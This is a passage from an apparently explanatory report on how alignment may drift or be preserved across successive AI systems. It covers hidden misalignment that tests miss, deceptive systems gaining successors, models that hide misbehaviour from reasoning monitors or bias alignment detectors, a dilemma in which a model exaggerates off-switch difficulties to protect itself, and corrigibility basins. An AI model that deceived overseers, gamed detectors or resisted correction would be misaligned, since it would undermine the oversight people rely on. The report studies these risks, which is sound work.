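People can also set up a transmission chain without training anything, by feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* studies such chains, keeping the model, the prompt and the method of choosing words fixed. It stresses that these chains differ from model collapse, since no weights change and sentences can even become more diverse along the chain.

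One prediction of the theory of iterated learning is that the chain will forget its starting text. A model that samples its words nearly meets the conditions for this, though forgetting could take a very long time. If the model always picks the most likely word, its outputs must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many texts of limited length. Different starting texts can then lead to different endings, each with its own basin of attraction.

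The second prediction, that the long-run distribution will match the learner's prior, holds only for Bayesian learners who sample their hypotheses. A model that rephrases a paragraph need not be such a learner, and the prompt's wording also affects how the text changes at each step. A chain that stabilizes is therefore consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it. A proper test needs a separate measurement of the prior, as in the experiment where students' responses drifted towards the rising line that people were already known to prefer.

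These chains can still reveal a model's attractors with little compute, and an AI agent that works from its own notes for days is in a similar position. But the agent's weights stay the same, so it goes through no generations in the sense used here, and restarting it from clean notes undoes any drift.

### Harm rates across successive releases

Giving the same test to successive releases seems to be the most direct way to look for alignment drift. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models and later a successor of each, using 726 prompts that professional testers had written to provoke harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with images. Human raters gave more than 82,000 ratings of how harmful the answers were.

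| Older model → newer model | Attack success rate, older | Attack success rate, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

These rates come from the paper's appendix and agree with the changes it reports. The main text gives different figures for some of the older models, including rates below 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the exact values are somewhat uncertain.

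Two families got worse and two got better, as we would expect on average if each family were equally likely to do either. Changes could also go both ways within a family. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate of attacks with images rose from 9% to 27%, while that of text-only attacks fell from 30% to 26%.

Some of the change may come from the measurement. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. Stricter raters in the second round would have made all the newer models look worse, which could have exaggerated the two declines but can't explain the two improvements. Refusals also affect the comparison because they count as harmless, and the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than the older ones. If their developers wanted fewer refusals and accepted a somewhat higher risk, part of the increase in measured harm reflects a change in what they intended,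 which isn't a loss of alignment by the definition used here.

Even a perfect measurement would reveal little about inheritance. Ford and colleagues had access only through the companies' public interfaces, so they couldn't know whether GPT-5 received weights, training data, grades or anything else from GPT-4o. Pixtral Large may have inherited little from Pixtral 12B, even though the same company made both. The developers also retrained and tested each model before release, so an inherited fault that they repaired would not show up in the measurement, and a fault introduced by new training data would look the same as an inherited one.

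An experimenter trying to isolate copying error would have to build two successors by the same process, changing only whether they learn from an aligned or a misaligned predecessor. Any consistent difference between the successors would be inherited. The subliminal-learning experiments come close to this for animal preferences by comparing students with an untrained baseline. Repeating the comparison over several generations, with a trait that matters for safety, would show whether the difference fades, persists or grows.

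## Selection by tests that miss some misalignment

In Eigen's model, selection acts on replication itself, so a mutant that replicates slowly always leaves fewer copies. Developers can select for alignment only indirectly, through test results, so a misaligned system that passes every test can leave as many successors as an aligned one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are many separate lineages and 2% of the aligned ones become misaligned in each generation. Tests find 90% of these faults, which developers correct at once, and the rest are permanent. The aligned share then shrinks by 0.2% per generation, and half the lineages have become misaligned after about 347 generations. If tests miss half of the faults, this takes only about 69 generations.

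| Share of faults that tests miss | Loss per generation | Generations until half the lineages are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 35 |
| Half | 1% | 69 |
| A tenth | 0.2% | 347 |
| A hundredth | 0.02% | 3,466 |

These figures depend on why the tests miss a fault. If they miss it by bad luck, the next generation's tests have another 90% chance of finding it, and the aligned share settles at about 99.8%. The table applies only if tests that miss a fault once miss it every time, as they would if they couldn't tell a faulty system from a sound one. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) gives a general reason to expect some faults of this kind: different internal failures can produce identical observable behaviour.

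Stricter selection doesn't help against such hidden faults either. It removes only candidates with visible faults, so σ stays at 1 for those with hidden ones.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses an equation by the geneticist George Price that separates the two influences. Let z be a system's alignment, f the number of successors it leaves, and f̄ the average of f. Then

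change in average alignment = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average change during copying,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely alignment and success go together, and the last average gives more weight to systems with more successors. For example, take 90 aligned systems, five misaligned ones that the tests catch and five that they miss. If only systems that pass have successors, the aligned share rises from 90% to 94.7%. If 2% of the aligned systems' successors then go wrong, it falls to 92.8%. Should all the new faults be hidden ones, the next round of testing will catch nothing. The covariance will be zero, leaving only the losses from copying.

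### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

In a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which states that an initially aligned AI system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep using fixed, unreliable measures to select for apparent alignment.

They imagine an agent with long-term memory whose values shift as it learns. Developers retrain agents they notice are misaligned, but a corrected agent can drift again, whereas one with unnoticed misalignment stays as it is. Hidden misalignment therefore becomes more common. New detection methods slow this process until some agents become misaligned in ways those methods also miss.

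The argument for the hypothesis starts from an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement of fast and slow molecules, and random motion will replace it with a more ordinary one. Alignment is also a very specific state, so random changes to a system's weights or memory should tend to destroy it. But Clymer and colleagues point out that hidden misalignment is specific too, because the system still has to pass all the tests. The argument is incomplete without a reason why drift would go mainly in one direction.

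Their candidate is the counting argument that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. Suppose that changes move a system at random among the configurations that pass the tests, and that each move is as likely as its reverse. If there are 99 misaligned configurations for every aligned one, the system will be aligned 1% of the time in the long run. In the two-state chain, recovery is then possible but 99 times less likely than loss.

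However, training favors some configurations over others. Its inductive bias could make a small set of aligned configurations much easier to reach than a large set of misaligned ones, and Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can influence this bias by choosing the training text. The count alone also doesn't determine how quickly a system would drift. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of the empirical claims behind the counting argument.

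The second half of the hypothesis, that selection on fixed measures eventually stops working, is based on a common problem in training. A language model trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to produce answers that score well without being good, so developers limit the number of training steps. Clymer and colleagues expect drift to lead, in much the same way, to misalignment that a fixed set of alignment tests misses. The comparison assumes that drift pushes steadily towards misalignment, as training pushes towards a higher reward.

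### How quickly hidden misalignment could build up

To estimate the speed of drift, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents. All started aligned, but they differed at random in how likely they were to drift and how easy their misalignment was to detect. Drift was surprisingly slow. The aligned share fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest.

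After 100 steps, selection can weed out agents that drift about once every 100 steps, but it can barely distinguish those that drift once in 1,000 steps from those that drift once in 10,000. The expected time before an agent drifts therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose the chance of undetected drift at each step is 2% divided by the step number. About 90% of agents are still aligned after 100 steps and 82% after 10,000. If the chance stayed at 2%, only 13% would be aligned after 100 steps.

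The slowdown continues only while there are slower drifters left to select. If half the agents drift with a probability of 10% per step and the other half with 1%, the average drift probability starts at 5.5%. Among agents that have not yet drifted, it falls to 2.2% after 20 steps and 1.1% after 50, but never below 1%. Clymer and colleagues found that when fewer agents started with a drift probability near zero, hidden misalignment had more time to build up before the rate levelled off. A company that trains four candidates per generation would also be much less likely to find a rare, very stable one than a simulation with 10,000 agents.

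Gradient descent adjusts one model a little at a time instead of choosing among many. Clymer and colleagues represented it with four numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and noise of an alignment detector. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, while an occasional push lowers alignment. The reading is the sum of alignment and bias, disturbed by noise and capped at 1. Training can also change the bias, as it might for a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity.

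In a version without noise, the model starts with an alignment of 1 and a bias of 0. A push lowers alignment to 0.9, so the detector also reads 0.9, and training brings the reading back to 1. Raising alignment and raising the bias improve the reading equally, so if both adjust at the same speed, alignment recovers only half the loss, to 0.95, and the bias rises to 0.05, which hides the other half. After ten such pushes, each followed by training, alignment is 0.5 and so is the bias, yet the detector still reads 1.

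In the full model, noise alone also made the detector exaggerate, because a higher bias keeps noisy readings from falling below the cap. But when Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for distorting the detector, alignment no longer dropped to zero. Such a penalty could exist in practice if the detector relies on internal representations that the model also needs for its work, and whether alignment persists would then depend on how large the penalty is. Developers can avoid this mechanism by using a detector only to measure models, not to train them, but if they discard the models that fail, they are still selecting on its readings.

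### The evidence on drift

Clymer and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Some papers suggest that AI systems may drift into misalignment by default, and others that training against unreliable measures of alignment may not work. But the hypothesis also predicts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers didn't train it to be honest or harmless, would be much more likely than other models to pursue misaligned goals, and its written reasoning seems mostly benign. Most of the misalignment that Clymer and colleagues knew of also looked like characters from the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had arrived at by chance.

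They also ran a small experiment on whether alignment drifts when nothing selects for it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-70B, an open-weight model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave both models dilemmas in which they had to choose between obeying the law and protecting themselves. In one, the model had to supply technical arguments about a proposed law requiring off-switches for advanced AI. It could assess the difficulties honestly or exaggerate them to keep its own freedom.

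LLaMA-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which isn't what we'd expect from steady drift, and the researchers couldn't explain why the models differed. The experiment tested only the first half of the hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether hidden misalignment builds up under selection.

Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. They guess that it will prove either wrong or harmless in the future, since drift may be too slow to outpace improvements in detection. They compare developers to a regime that spends a tenth of national income on finding rebels, and note that religions and ideologies have survived with far weaker defences. They still consider the hypothesis a real possibility, because more capable systems might drift faster and be harder to correct.

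### When deception improves the score

In the cases so far, a hidden fault has given a system no advantage over an aligned one. Harris considers a worse case, in which people decide which systems get computing power to build successors, and a system that deceives them gets more. In his model, a system's fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and deception, and successors inherit the two independently.

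He also assumes that fitness has an upper limit, and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only copies of itself. Good designs therefore can't disappear by accident. Under these assumptions, he proves that the population's average fitness approaches the highest fitness any reachable design could have. If capability can contribute at most 6 and deception at most 2, the highest fitness is 8, which requires maximising both. Locked copies resemble the old checkpoints that developers keep, and they preserve deception as reliably as capability if selection rewards both.

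Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Systems might still find ways to score well without doing what the task's designers wanted, but selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving people. Objective criteria are easier to set for capability than for alignment, which depends on what overseers intend and is hard to score without anyone's judgement. Harris's model leaves out communication between AI systems and their responses to what people do.

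The theorem assumes that deception adds to fitness on balance, but tests can make that assumption false. Suppose a deceptive system gets 10% more successors than an honest one if the tests miss it, and none if they catch it. Deception then spreads only if the tests catch fewer than about 9% of cases. But the tests may catch some kinds of deception much more often than others, and a kind they never catch will spread however well they catch the rest.

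Eicher's single-author preprint *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) studies a similar process in a computer simulation. Each "belief" in the simulation is an abstract pair of numbers, a signal that measures how well the belief does on an alignment test and a value that measures its real effect on the world. A deceptive belief has a positive signal and a negative value. Each simulated AI model holds a fixed number of beliefs, and its test score is a weighted average of the signals of the beliefs that the questions activate.

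The number of successors a model leaves is proportional to e^(βF), where F is its score and β is the strength of selection. A score 0.1 higher brings about 11% more successors at β = 1 and 4.5 times as many at β = 15. The real value of a model's beliefs affects its reproduction only through the score.

In the simplest version, signal and value follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, so the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

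1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π.

The initial share of deceptive beliefs was 25% when the test was unrelated to real value and about 10% when the correlation was 0.8. With the unrelated test, selection raised the share to about 35%. It removed beliefs that scored badly, but half of the remaining ones were harmful. With a perfect correlation, there were no deceptive beliefs at the start or the end.

Stronger selection barely changed the final average value, which was between 0.17 and 0.23 at every strength tested, compared with about 0.40 for a perfectly informative test. This version had no mutation, so selection could only act on the sets of beliefs present at the start, and making it stronger mostly made the population settle sooner.

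Eicher then drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the initial beliefs, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. The 10% covers only beliefs from the deceptive group, while the 32% covers every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral group. Measured the second way, the initial share could have been above 10%, so the increase could be smaller than it appears.

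Adding mutation, which swapped some inherited beliefs for random ones, made the gap between score and value clearer. Under the strongest selection, the average score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it, because mutation gave selection more variation to act on. But with mutation, real value was slightly lower under stronger selection (−0.083 at β = 15, against −0.058 at β = 1).

In the last set of simulations, Eicher changed the tests. Evaluators who gradually got better at recognising real value reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the average score fell by 0.10. Eicher regards the lower score as an economic loss, although it may partly reflect more accurate marking. Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs lowered average value by 0.06 when used alone. Only the combination of improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation did well on every measure,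 raising average value by 0.12 and cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points without significantly changing the average score.

Eicher concludes that this combination also improved the score, but the paper's figures show no improvement. Eicher also didn't test the measures in pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are necessary. More importantly, beliefs in the simulation don't interact, and even a very harmful one never leads anyone to withdraw a model. The simulation shows what selection on an imperfect score can do under these assumptions, but its percentages aren't estimates for real AI systems.

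*Evolving Deception* (2026) studies language-model agents instead of abstract beliefs. The agents compete in a bidding arena and revise their own strategies over repeated rounds. The paper describes how this competition makes deceptive strategies emerge, intensify and stabilise. The pressure comes from rivals, so the experiment doesn't show that alignment tests have the same effect.

### Alignment that costs more than it earns

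A hidden fault can also spread because alignment takes resources away from replication. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that either use all their resources to replicate or use a fraction c of them to provide a service to humans. They call the second behaviour aligned. Their definition is based on benefit to humans, while the one used so far is based on what overseers intend.

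While humans control replication, they can penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, that is, serving only their own replication. Lo and Zhao give an example in which humans misjudge a tenth of aligned systems and a tenth of self-directed ones. Actually serving humans takes 10% of a system's resources, while a self-directed system can use 15% to appear aligned and escape all penalties. The table shows how many successors each type leaves, relative to an unpenalised self-directed system.

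| Reduction in successors as a penalty | Openly self-directed | Really aligned | Only apparently aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

A weak penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of being aligned, and a very strong one favours pretence, because humans sometimes penalise aligned systems by mistake but never the successful pretenders. In this example, only penalties between about 12% and 56% favour real alignment. If pretence were less of a disadvantage than real service, no penalty would favour real alignment. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment that fits this pattern. Researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and under strong training pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

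Suppose humans have nevertheless established real alignment, and their control then ends. If they treat aligned and self-directed systems equally from then on, serving humans slows the aligned systems' reproduction and gives them no offsetting advantage. Their service may benefit humanity and so help AI systems in general, but that help also reaches self-directed systems. In Eigen's terms, if aligned systems reproduce 5% more slowly, σ is 0.95, and alignment dies out even if every copy is perfect.

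Lo and Zhao calculate how fast this happens if 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, of its starting value. If half the systems were aligned at the start, about 7% would be aligned at the end.

Alignment can survive without control if humans favour aligned systems in some other way. Systems in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable all of them. If humans then restore mainly the systems that have helped them, alignment makes a lineage more likely to survive such a failure. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which uses the same evolutionary framework, has a similar result for agents that choose between completing a task and behaving properly. A lineage that always chooses the task disappears the first time its environment rewards proper behaviour.

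Insurance of this kind requires accurate judgement. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each AI generation, and s the probability that humans restore an aligned system. They restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If AI systems can't recover by themselves and humans offer no other rewards, selection favours an aligned share of

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of alignment, the formula gives these shares:

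| Accuracy of human judgement, s | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 85% | 0 |

Here, selection favours no alignment at all when accuracy is below about 86%. The invented example at the start of this section had no such threshold, because better tests only slowed the loss. The required accuracy rises if AI systems can partly recover without help. Once their own capacity for recovery reaches about a fifth of what humans provide, even perfect judgement isn't enough for selection to favour alignment. Lo and Zhao describe such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

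A decline in alignment may be hard to notice at first, because self-directed systems that start out rare take time to spread. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which selection favoured aligned shares of 48%, 38% and 20% after human control ended. In all three, the average aligned share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation. The median time to get close to the final share ranged from 12 to 45 human generations.

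## Proofreading, redundancy and systems that correct their successors

Repair, unlike selection, can preserve alignment even if aligned systems leave no more successors than misaligned ones. Suppose a correcting step removes a fraction d of all copying errors in Eigen's model. The error rate per symbol falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − d), and the limit on length becomes

L < ln σ / ((1 − q)(1 − d)).

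Removing nine errors in ten allows a message to be ten times as long. Some RNA viruses seem to have gained their long genomes this way.

### How coronaviruses keep long genomes

Most RNA viruses copy their genomes without correcting errors. *Structural and molecular basis of mismatch correction and ribavirin excision* gives their error rate as between one per million symbols and one per ten thousand each time the virus infects a cell. Smith and Denison (2013), in *Coronaviruses as DNA Wannabes*, put the theoretical limit on an RNA virus's genome at around 15,000 symbols, but coronavirus genomes reach 32,000. If every RNA virus makes about one mutation per copy, as *Infidelity of SARS-CoV Nsp14-Exonuclease Mutant Virus Replication* assumes for the sake of argument, a virus with 30,000 symbols has to copy each symbol twice as accurately as one with 15,000.

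ExoN, the coronaviruses' correcting enzyme, helps them copy this accurately. When the copying enzyme adds a wrong symbol to the end of the growing strand, ExoN cuts that symbol off so the copying enzyme can try again. *Structural and molecular basis of mismatch correction and ribavirin excision* recounts a prediction that the geneticist John Drake made well before anyone discovered ExoN. He argued that RNA viruses would need several genes from their hosts to copy much more accurately, and that much larger genomes would follow.

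The pattern across viruses fits his prediction. *The Footprint of Genome Architecture in the Largest Genome Expansion* (Lauber, Goeman and colleagues, 2013) reports that ExoN occurs only in nidoviruses, the group that includes coronaviruses, and only in those with more than 20,000 symbols. All other known RNA viruses with an undivided genome are smaller. Biologists once thought that a nidovirus of 33,500 symbols was close to the upper limit, but *A planarian nidovirus expands the limits of RNA genome size* (Saberi, Gulyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer one from a flatworm. However, all nidoviruses share an ancestor, so the link between ExoN and genome length may reflect a single evolutionary event.

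When researchers disabled ExoN in two coronaviruses, mutation rose 15- to 20-fold, which implies that ExoN normally removes about 93 to 95% of errors. By the formula above, that would allow genomes 15 to 20 times as long, but coronavirus genomes are only about twice the 15,000-symbol limit. Something else may restrict their length, or their copying enzyme may be less accurate than those of other viruses. They may also have a safety margin, since both viruses survived without ExoN, although Smith and Denison report that this made them 160 to 300 times as sensitive to the mutagen 5-fluorouracil.

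Attempts to disable ExoN in SARS-CoV-2 had produced no living virus. In *Recovery of proofreading-impaired SARS-CoV-2 reveals a mutator phenotype*, He, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore damaged the enzyme to different degrees. A virus with nearly normal ExoN activity grew like the original. One with much weaker activity took about two weeks to appear instead of three to six days, formed much smaller plaques and accumulated mutations across its genome. Repeated attempts with the most severely damaged enzyme produced no virus. The researchers conclude that SARS-CoV-2 needs a minimum of ExoN activity.

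This need not be an error threshold in Eigen's sense. ExoN may also help coronaviruses evade their host's defences, and *Mutation Rates, Mutation Frequencies, and Proofreading-Repair Activities in RNA Virus Genetics* reports that disabling ExoN impairs the production of viral RNA. The most damaged virus could have failed for one of those reasons before errors had time to build up.

Proofreading raises Q but can't restore what a lineage has already lost. ExoN acts on the end of the new strand while the old one serves as its template. An error that escapes becomes part of the template for the next copy, and even a perfect proofreader would then preserve it. When He and colleagues sequenced the weakened virus over successive rounds of growth, the damage to its proofreading gene was still there each time. Restoring what was lost requires a separate record, such as the monastery's older manuscript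 or a developer's old checkpoint.

### Majority votes and shared failures

One can also correct errors by making several copies and comparing them. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this in 1956, when he asked how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. Suppose three components do the same calculation and the machine accepts the majority's answer. If each fails independently with probability ε, the majority is wrong when two or three of them fail, which has probability

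3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If each component fails 10% of the time, the majority fails 2.8% of the time.

Now suppose that half of each component's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a faulty power supply. In 5% of cases they all fail together. In the other 95%, each fails about 5.3% of the time, and the majority is wrong in 0.8% of those cases. The total is about 5.8%, twice as high as before, although no component has become less reliable.

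| Number of components | Majority wrong, failures independent | Majority wrong, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

Adding redundant components prevents nearly all independent failures but none of the failures the components share. A developer who uses nine models to grade a successor's answers gains little from the last six if all nine learned from the same data.

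Something also has to count the votes. If the voter reports the wrong result with probability v, the final answer can't be wrong less often than v, however many components vote. This matters most in a long chain, where each stage works on the output of the one before. Suppose that every component takes the majority of three independent inputs and then makes an error of its own with probability v. If a share x of one stage's outputs is wrong, the share in the next is

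x′ = v + (1 − 2v)(3x² − 2x³).

Starting from correct inputs, the share of wrong answers to a yes-or-no question settles at these levels:

| Voter's own error rate, v | Wrong answers in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 15% | 31% |
| Above 16.7% | 50% |

An output that is wrong 50% of the time carries no information about the original input. Voting preserves some information through any number of stages if the error rate is below one in six. Above that limit, all information is eventually lost. The benefit of voting below the limit is large. Without it, an error rate of 1% per stage would make about 43% of answers wrong after 100 stages.

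Keeping the inputs independent takes many components. The final component needs three separate inputs, which need nine between them, and so on, so the tenth stage back has 59,049 components. Von Neumann also worked out a design that needs fewer components and carries each signal on a bundle of redundant wires.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the same idea to training AI systems. He hoped to build a strong system by combining many runs of a weaker one, and then to repeat the process with the result. But using more runs raises the chance that at least one fails. If a task needs ten runs, each has a 1% chance of failing, and any failure spoils the result, the result will be bad nearly 10% of the time. Christiano called his proposed remedy reliability amplification.

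In the simplest voting scheme, three copies of a system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. If all three copies are aligned, the chosen action is good. If two are misaligned, the chosen action is probably bad, but this is rare when copies fail independently. How much voting helps therefore depends mainly on the case with one misaligned copy. If the other two can't tell its proposal from a good one, the final choice is random, and voting is no better than relying on a single copy.

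Suppose that the two aligned copies always recognise the bad proposal, so that the three-component formula applies, and that each round of building a stronger system multiplies the failure rate by ten. A failure rate of 0.1% rises to 1%, and the vote cuts it to 0.03%, so the system becomes both stronger and more reliable. A rate of 1% rises to 10%, and the vote cuts it only to 2.8%. After the next round it is about 19%. In this example, reliability improves only if the starting rate is below about a third of 1%. Christiano argued more generally that if voting reduces small error rates more than proportionally, a sufficiently reliable starting system can become both stronger and more reliable.

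He also saw several ways the comparison with von Neumann's components fails. A calculation has one right answer, but there may be many good ways to run a research project, and aligned copies that each favour a different one may fail to form a majority. A plan can also take many steps, so when the group votes for one copy's plan, the others have to understand it well enough to take over if that copy later fails. And a misaligned copy that is much cleverer than the others could bias the discussion in ways they can't detect.

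A more basic difficulty is that copies of a model have the same weights and so tend to fail on the same inputs. If a question misleads each copy 60% of the time, taking a majority vote of three raises the error rate to about 65%, even when the copies fail independently. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, which his scheme would also have to solve. MIRI, an AI alignment research institute, published a critique of the whole approach. Its author could not find any consistent set of details that would make the entire scheme work, and thought that Christiano's answers to some objections made others harder to meet.

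### Corrigibility as a basin of attraction

Voting corrects a system from outside. In *Corrigibility*, a June 2017 essay, Christiano argued that some systems would also help to correct themselves and their successors. He uses "corrigible" to include keeping overseers informed and in control.

An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its own preferences. If its preferences are a distorted version of what its overseers want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion, and further errors may add to it. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share the *overseers'* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseers would like the next version to be more accurate. A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads towards the same good outcome, which gives corrigibility a basin of attraction. Christiano compared the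 lineage to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than on a balance beam.

He thought the claim depends on why a system is corrigible. If a system accepts correction only because it thinks it shares its overseers' long-term aims, a slight difference in those aims could make them adversaries. He preferred systems that act on their overseers' short-term preferences, which normally include being able to switch the system off. He expected this to be easy to learn, since a system can predict that people dislike being deceived without having a detailed model of them. He admitted that his argument was informal and that some small changes could still push a system out of the basin.

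Christiano gave no equations. The toy model that follows is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let m be the level of defects in a system's corrigibility, from 0 (it helps fully with correction) to 1 (it doesn't help at all). Each generation adds new defects e. Repair removes more when there are more defects to find, but defective systems do less of it, so the amount removed is r·m(1 − m). The next generation's level is then

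m′ = m + e − r·m(1 − m),

with m going no higher than 1. The level stays the same when e = r·m(1 − m), which has two solutions:

m = (1 ± √(1 − 4e/r))/2.

With r = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the two equilibria are about 0.11 and 0.89. A lineage that starts below 0.89 settles near 0.11, while one that starts above 0.89 deteriorates until nothing is left.

| Defects at the start | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 |
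|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |

The basin is very broad here, as Christiano claimed, but it shrinks as new defects become more common. At e = 0.1, the lineage settles at 0.28 and the tipping point falls to 0.72. At e = 0.12, the lineage settles at 0.40 and the tipping point is 0.60. The two values meet at e = r/4, or 0.125, and above that no starting point is safe. The earlier two-state chain has no such limit, because its chance of recovery doesn't depend on how bad the system has become.

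Just above the limit, the decline is easy to miss. At e = 0.13, the defect level of a lineage that starts without defects is 0.44 after 15 generations and only 0.55 after 35. This slow rise could be mistaken for stability, but the level reaches 1 in generation 55.

### Objections to the basin

The basin claim is that a corrigible system will stay corrigible and a partly corrigible one will become more so. The toy model guarantees both when e is small because it assumes that repair always reduces defects, that every defect is equally easy to find, and that a single number describes the system. Real systems can change in many ways, and a change might weaken a system's ability to notice problems or alter what it understands by correction. Its own checks could then miss the damage. A system that behaves almost corrigibly may also need an entirely different design to become fully corrigible, in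 which case small improvements won't be enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility to AI research, worried that a system could seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it became more intelligent and reconsidered the same principle. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. He also expected more capable systems to be better at predicting what their overseers would object to. But he conceded that corrigibility learned from training can fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against such failures.

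Jeremy Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), objects mainly to the idea that repeated testing and fixing will bring a lineage into the basin. He imagines engineers who may test a new cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can soon fix every leak that shows up on the lake, but working out how the ocean differs requires a theory of waves, rust and metal. For an AI system, the equivalent of the storm comes when it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen argues that developers have no comparable theory of how training shapes behaviour under those conditions. Their easiest fix is to train against examples of the fault, which may remove the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. The system can't help much either,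 because it too would be guessing about situations it hasn't met.

The toy model can include this objection if a tenth of new defects are hidden from both the developers and the system, so that nothing removes them. With r = 0.5 and e = 0.05 as before, hidden defects rise by 0.005 per generation. After 40 generations they reach 0.2, while visible defects have risen only from about 0.10 to 0.13. After 80 generations the hidden defects have weakened repair so much that no safe level remains. Hidden misalignment also built up in the previous section's examples, but there it didn't make other faults harder to repair.

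One commenter asked Gillen why a system couldn't notice a problem just as it begins to matter and report it while it still wants to help. People often change their habits slowly, and many lose their religion in stages. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases but expected most such changes to be fast, or too messy to catch. Another commenter asked whether his argument assumes that the system had no corrigible motive to begin with. Gillen answered that the argument rests on underspecification, meaning that training that passes every available test still leaves room for many kinds of flaw. This is close to the counting argument behind the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, and the same reply about inductive bias applies.

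Gillen considers failure close to certain on the present path. He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that tests would miss and judging how likely they were, and he acknowledges that this method could have made it too high or too low. He accepts that better tools for inspecting models would help, but thinks the benefit would soon level off. Max Harms had proposed a similar basin, and Gillen reports some success in persuading him and Seth Herd, both targets of his argument.

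If corrigibility won't reliably pass from one system to the next, developers could try to make passing it on part of a system's goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to do this. An agent that earns rewards has a reason to resist an update if it expects to earn less afterwards. The proposal has the agent predict what it would earn if it could prevent the update without penalty, then uses that prediction to set its reward for accepting the update, so that it gains nothing by resisting. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents the first one creates. The evidence so far comes from two gridworlds, simulated environments in which an agent moves between squares, so it's unclear whether the method would work for large language models.

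### Repair by automated researchers

Language models can already repair other models to some extent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of failure in small models (about two to seven billion weights). The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

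Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly read the relevant research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score combined three to five public tests of the failure, and a method scored zero if it left the model no better on any one of them. The agents knew which tests were used but never saw the questions. The researchers barred them from copying behaviour from a stronger model and rejected methods that significantly reduced the trained model's general abilities.

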